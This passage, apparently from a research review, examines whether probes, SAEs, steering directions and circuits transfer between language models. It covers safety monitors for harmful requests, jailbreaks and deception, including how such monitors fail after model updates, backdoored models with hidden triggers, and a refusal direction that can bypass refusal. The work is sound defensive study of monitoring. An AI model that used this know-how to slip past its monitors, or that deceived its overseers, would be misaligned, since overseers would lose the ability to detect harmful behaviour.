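| Probe | The new model represents the property in a way the moved probe can read | Detection and false-alarm rates on labelled examples, at a threshold fixed in advance, compared with a classifier that sees only the text | The monitor misses harmful requests or blocks harmless ones |
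| SAE or feature labels | Each reused latent responds to the same inputs as before | Whether the old labels predict the latents' activity on new texts | An auditor misreads the model, or concludes that it lacks a dangerous feature |
| Steering direction | Adding the direction changes behaviour in the same way | The effect on new prompts at a fixed side effect, compared with the model's own direction and a random one | A safeguard does nothing or damages other behaviour |
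| Circuit | The matched components do the same work | Ablation of the matched circuit and of an unrelated one | A developer or regulator relies on an explanation that is false for the model in use |

Passing one of these tests doesn't imply passing another. A probe needs only a correlation between the activations and the property, whereas the steering and circuit claims are causal.

### Probes on successive versions of one model

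Moving a probe to a new model should be easiest when that model is a further-trained version of the old one, because the two start with the same coordinates. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes for harmful requests on four base models, which had learned only to predict text. Tsatsos then applied the probes unchanged to two successors of each base model, a chat model and a model trained on another model's written reasoning. The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but the probes' AUROC changed by at most 0.027 on XSTest, a set of safe and unsafe prompts that share alarming words.

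*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) found much more damage. Duan froze probes for four properties and then updated the two models underneath. Quantisation, which stores the weights less precisely, lowered AUROC by 0.05 or more in at most 3.3 percent of cases, while fine-tuning did so in 43 to 54 percent. Across all the updates, 57 percent of cases with privacy probes showed a drop this large, compared with 8 percent of cases with probes trained on XSTest. The two studies therefore agree where they overlap, but Tsatsos's good result may not extend to other properties.

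AUROC does not depend on the threshold that a deployed monitor needs. If an update raises every score by the same amount, AUROC stays the same while more harmless prompts exceed the threshold. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set thresholds that flagged 1 percent of harmless prompts, then replaced the model with a later public release. In their first set of tests, mostly updates from a base model to a chat model, the false-alarm rate at least doubled in eight of nine cases, with the largest rise from 1.01 to 15.12 percent. In a second set, mostly updates to models that could already follow instructions, the rate doubled in two of nine cases and fell by more than half in one.

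The fall in detection rate was the more dangerous change. When Mistral-7B-Instruct went from version 0.1 to 0.2, the probe's detection rate fell from 74 to 37 percent, although its AUROC fell only from 0.978 to 0.973. AUROC changed by no more than 0.0058 in any case in either set, and all 18 would have passed Duan's criteria.

The two studies also report different results for repairs. Duan ran the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models, fitted a map between their activations, and reported that this repaired all 111 cases that needed it. Duan counted a case as repaired if the map recovered half of the lost AUROC or brought it above 0.70. Shire and Kim fitted a similar map by ridge regression, but the false-alarm rate still missed its target by a factor of more than 1.5 in all nine cases of each set. Recalculating the threshold on stored harmless prompts did return the rate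 to its target in all nine cases of the first set. A plan for reusing a probe should therefore specify the threshold and acceptable error rates as well as the AUROC.

It should also specify where in the text the probe reads. In *Represented but misread* (2026), probes for authorship transferred between base and post-trained models with little loss at the positions of the text itself, but less well at the position where the model forms its answer. Probe design also matters. In *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026), one type of probe kept an AUROC of about 0.75 from an early training checkpoint to the final one, while another type fell from 0.67 to 0.56.

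### What has to align between model families

Between separately trained models, a probe needs a map from one set of activations to the other. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, show that the map can ignore most of what the models represent. Suppose a team has *k* linear probes and stacks their directions as the rows of a matrix *W*. If a change *v* in the activations satisfies

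*Wv* = 0

then no probe's score changes, so the probes can't see *v*. Lee and Kondor treat activations that differ only by such invisible changes as equivalent. What remains, which they call the probe-visible quotient, has at most *k* dimensions. They prove that if the probes on two models can produce the same set of scores on every input, the two quotients correspond exactly, however different the rest of the activations are.

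This makes the universality requirement much weaker. With 11 probes, the models have to match on at most 11 dimensions out of thousands. But the theorem assumes that the same probe scores can be obtained from both models, which is what a universality claim has to establish.

Lee and Kondor tested the idea by moving 11 probes from Qwen2.5-7B to other models. They fitted the map between models on unlabelled texts. The table gives results for five of the probes on Mistral-7B, which comes from a different developer, and on a network with random weights.

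| Probe | AUROC on Qwen | After moving to Mistral | After moving to a random network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.51 |
| Toxicity | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| Moderation | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.51 |
| Harmful content | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| Jailbreaking | 0.97 | 0.67 | 0.52 |

The jailbreaking probe, which detects attempts to trick a model into ignoring its safety training, was among the best on Qwen and the worst on Mistral. The harmful-content probe's score hardly dropped, but it was low to begin with, and the random network already scored 0.63.

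Lee and Kondor also propose a warning sign for concepts that a set of probes doesn't cover. They calculate how much of a new probe's direction lies within the space spanned by the existing ones. For a privacy probe, this was only 1.4 percent. On Mistral, that probe had an AUROC of 0.68 under their restricted map and 0.93 under a map of the full activations. They say the full map hides a gap in coverage, but the privacy probe did work under it, and the jailbreaking probe did badly even though it was one of the 11. The warning sign shows which transfers the existing probes support, but a team still needs target labels to find out which ones succeed.

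### Does a deception probe carry across families?

A probe for deception would be especially valuable, because a model that lies well gives no sign of it in its output. Nyoma (2026) claims in *Rift* that such a probe works across model families. In the test, Qwen2.5-1.5B, Phi-3-mini and SmolLM2-1.7B each answered questions about 24 facts truthfully, and also lied about them when a role-playing prompt told them to.

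To give the models a common format, Nyoma ran 48 neutral prompts, called anchors, through each of them. If *a*₁ to *a*₄₈ are a model's activations on the anchors, any other activation *h* becomes the list

*r*(*h*) = (cos(*h*, *a*₁), …, cos(*h*, *a*₄₈))

where each entry is a cosine similarity. The list has 48 entries whatever the model's width, and rotating the model's coordinates doesn't change it. Stretching them does, however. Lee and Kondor prove that two models with identical outputs can have final-layer activations that differ by a stretch as well as a rotation, so anchor codes could miss a correspondence that a fitted map would find.

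Nyoma standardised the codes within each model, trained a probe on one family and tested it on another. AUROC averaged 0.933 over the six pairings and ranged from 0.87 to 0.98. When the test lies also came from a different kind of prompt, a bluffing game, the average across families was 0.821.

Differences between the prompts could explain these scores. The honest prompts were short, direct questions, while the lying prompts were longer and set up a game, so a classifier that saw only the prompts could probably have told them apart, whichever model was tested. Tsatsos compared probes with a text-only classifier for harmful requests, and on one set of prompts the probes' lead was as small as 0.03. Nyoma reports no text-only baseline for the transfer between families.

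Nyoma controlled for prompt length by adding filler to the honest prompts until they were as long as the lying ones. Transfer between Qwen and SmolLM2 stayed high, at 0.87 to 0.90, but transfer in the pairings with Phi-3 collapsed or reversed. The score from Qwen to Phi-3 fell from 0.96 to nearly 0, which means the probe ranked almost every honest answer as more deceptive than almost every lie. Nyoma found that filler changes Phi-3's codes unusually strongly but left the result unresolved. The probe may respond partly to the form of the prompt, since changing only the form of the honest prompts made them look like lies.

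The evidence supports a narrower claim, that a probe for instructed lies transfers between two small models. It doesn't yet cover lies that a model tells without being instructed to. When Nyoma put a model under social pressure without telling it to lie, it answered incorrectly on only one of 27 facts it could otherwise state correctly.

### A direction that reads well may steer badly

Nyoma also tried steering with the deception direction, but only within Qwen. In eight attempts each, adding the direction never produced a plausible false answer and subtracting it never restored a true one. A probe can therefore pass every transfer test and still be useless for steering the model.

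Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared the two uses directly, moving directions for truthfulness and sentiment between Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. They fitted linear maps between the models on neutral text. A steering direction δ is a change in the activations, so the map from model A to model B carries it forward:

δ_B = M_{A→B} δ_A

A probe *w* turns activations into a score. To use it on B, one first translates B's activations back into A's coordinates, which is the same as giving B the probe

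w_B = (M_{B→A})ᵀ w_A

The moved probes kept 81 to 91 percent of the above-chance AUROC of the target model's own probes. For example, if the target's own probe scored 0.97, a moved probe that kept 85 percent would score about 0.90. The moved steering directions kept 44 to 93 percent of the effect of the target's own directions when both had the same side effect on unrelated text. Steering lost more than probing in 11 of 12 comparisons.

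Sadeghi and Becker decided in advance to count keeping at least 80 percent as strong sharing and less than 50 percent as weak. Under that rule, nine of the 12 comparisons were inconclusive, mostly because steering fell between the two limits. The researchers report the difference as a tendency. Part of the loss may come from the maps, which fitted the texts about truthfulness and sentiment less well than neutral text.

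A safety team that transfers steering directions between models would need to know the worst result as well as the average, because it might be relying on a direction that fails. Chen and colleagues took directions that change the language of a response and transferred them between two sizes of Gemma 2. The results clustered at the extremes, with some languages transferring almost perfectly and others hardly at all. In *Atlas-Alignment* (2025), directions translated into a Llama model from labelled Gemma features trailed Llama's own by an average of 5.6 points on a measure of steering success, but an average can hide a direction that fails completely in some cases.

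*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) has a good design for such a test. The researchers fit the map between models on one set of concepts and steer with concepts whose word stems don't appear in that set. They compare each moved direction with the receiving model's own direction for the concept, a random direction, and a direction from a map fitted on shuffled pairs.

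Even a base model and its chat version can differ in how they refuse. *Base LLMs refuse too*, a forum post, reports that a refusal direction from a chat model could induce or bypass refusal in the corresponding base model, and that in two model families chat training had mainly strengthened an existing mechanism. In LLaMA 1 7B, however, chat training seemed to have added different mechanisms.

### Reused SAEs and borrowed circuits

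Teams that study fine-tuning often apply the original model's SAE to the fine-tuned model. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) does this with a Gemma model and argues that, because the SAE stays fixed, any change in its latents reflects a real change in the model. That is correct, but it doesn't show that the labels still apply. If a latent labelled "medical advice" becomes more active after fine-tuning, the model may be representing medical advice more often, or another feature may have moved into the direction the latent reads.

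Tsatsos describes earlier experiments with mixed results on whether SAEs trained on a base model work on its chat version. An SAE trained on base Mistral-7B preserved 98.85 percent of the chat version's predictive performance, almost as much as one trained on the chat version. The same approach reconstructed the activations of a small Gemma chat model poorly. Good reconstruction is also not enough to justify reusing labels, since in another comparison the base model's latents remained relevant in the chat models but activated in different patterns.

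A transferred SAE can still save compute if researchers train it further on the new model. Chen and colleagues found that an SAE moved from a small Pythia model to a larger one was clearly worse than one trained on the larger model, but starting from it reduced the compute needed for a good SAE by 30 to 50 percent.

The same goes for circuits. *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (2026) uses circuits from smaller models to predict which components matter in larger ones. Across two model families and six tasks, the predicted circuits often reproduced the larger model's behaviour, though results were worse for harder pairs of models. The researchers tested the predicted circuits in the larger model, so a wrong prediction would have wasted only the time spent checking it.

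Structural similarity alone is much weaker support. *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (2026) reports that circuits for the same task in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama models shared 38 to 82 percent of the edges found in either one. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) found average overlaps of 30 to 66 percent between variants of one task within one model. It also found that a circuit from one variant could recover only 39 percent of the model's behaviour on another variant, whose own circuit recovered 93 percent. The two studies built their circuits differently, so their percentages aren't directly comparable, but overlaps like these don't guarantee shared function. A company that cited such a circuit in a regulatory filing would face this uncertainty as well as the disagreement that Mahale found between analyses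 of a single model.

Some teams will want to use a finding from one model to fix a fault in another. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, argue that a testable debugging claim needs a stable causal unit, interventions with predictable effects, and clear criteria for success and failure. They mention a refusal feature that was found on chat-formatted text but failed to generalise to web text in the same model. Suppose a team believes that one feature makes two models flatter their users. It could require that the feature reappear in SAEs trained on both chat and web text, predict that suppressing it will at least halve the share of flattering answers in each model, and count the claim as false if suppressing another, equally active feature works just as well.

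### Is universality worth much if every tool needs checking?

Naseem hopes researchers can develop methods on small, easily studied models and apply them with confidence to the most capable ones, but acknowledges in the same survey that many circuits are specific to one model or task. Duan recommends rechecking probes after any fine-tuning, and Lee and Kondor think a successful transfer still needs further validation before deployment. If a team has to check every tool on every model anyway, universality in general seems to matter little.

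A tool moved from another model helps most when finding a new one takes much more work than checking the moved one. An ordinary probe takes about as much work to train as to check, because a team with enough labelled examples to check a moved probe can usually train a new one on them. Lee and Kondor's moved probes for toxicity and sentiment did at least as well as probes trained on 500 labelled examples from the target, which saves some labelling but not a large research effort. Finding a circuit or training an SAE takes much more work than testing one, so a good guess from another model is useful even if it is sometimes wrong. This use needs only a modest form of universality, in which guesses are right often enough to save more work than the checks take.

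Teams have the strongest reason to rely on universality when they can't check the tool properly, which is also when a false match is hardest to notice.

### Where local checks are hard

False alarms are usually easy to measure, because harmless examples are plentiful. Misses are harder to measure, because the team needs examples of the behaviour it wants to detect. By the same calculation as for held-out models, it needs 29 cases without a miss to show with 95 percent confidence that a probe detects at least 90 percent of such cases. If the behaviour occurs in one conversation in 10,000, the team would have to search about 290,000 conversations to find 29 cases. It can't use the probe to find them, because that search would leave out the misses it needs to count. Even as a filter, a probe with a 1 percent false-alarm rate would flag about 100 harmless conversations for each real case.

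For some behaviours, nobody can provide trusted labels. The output alone may not show whether a false statement is a lie or a mistake. Researchers therefore instruct models to lie, which gives them labelled examples, but these lies may differ from the ones they worry about. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), probes built for particular types of deception ranked among the top three for their own type in only 8 of 16 cases. The researchers are also unsure whether such probes work on systems that plan and use tools.

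A hidden trigger is harder still, since a team that doesn't know the trigger can't produce the behaviour to test on. Tsatsos cites work by MacDiarmid and colleagues on models that others had deliberately trained to misbehave when a trigger appeared. A direction that detected the misbehaviour carried over between models with the same base model, even when their hidden goals differed, but not between models with different base models. A team with a new base model would have had to build a new detector without a known example to work from.

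The team could partly make up for the missing examples by training copies of the target model to lie or to respond to a trigger, then testing the transferred probe on them at its planned threshold. If the probe misses the planted behaviour, the team should reject it. A probe that passes may still miss similar behaviour that a model learns without being deliberately trained to show it, because the model might represent that behaviour differently.

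The team could also measure how often similar probes transfer between models for which labels exist, and treat the target as one more draw from that population. Nine successes out of nine would again give a lower bound of 72 percent, but only for models and properties like the ones in the sample. Deception isn't obviously like sentiment or toxicity, and an average over easy properties would make the transfer look safer than it is. The team therefore has to fix the list of properties in advance, along with the list of models.
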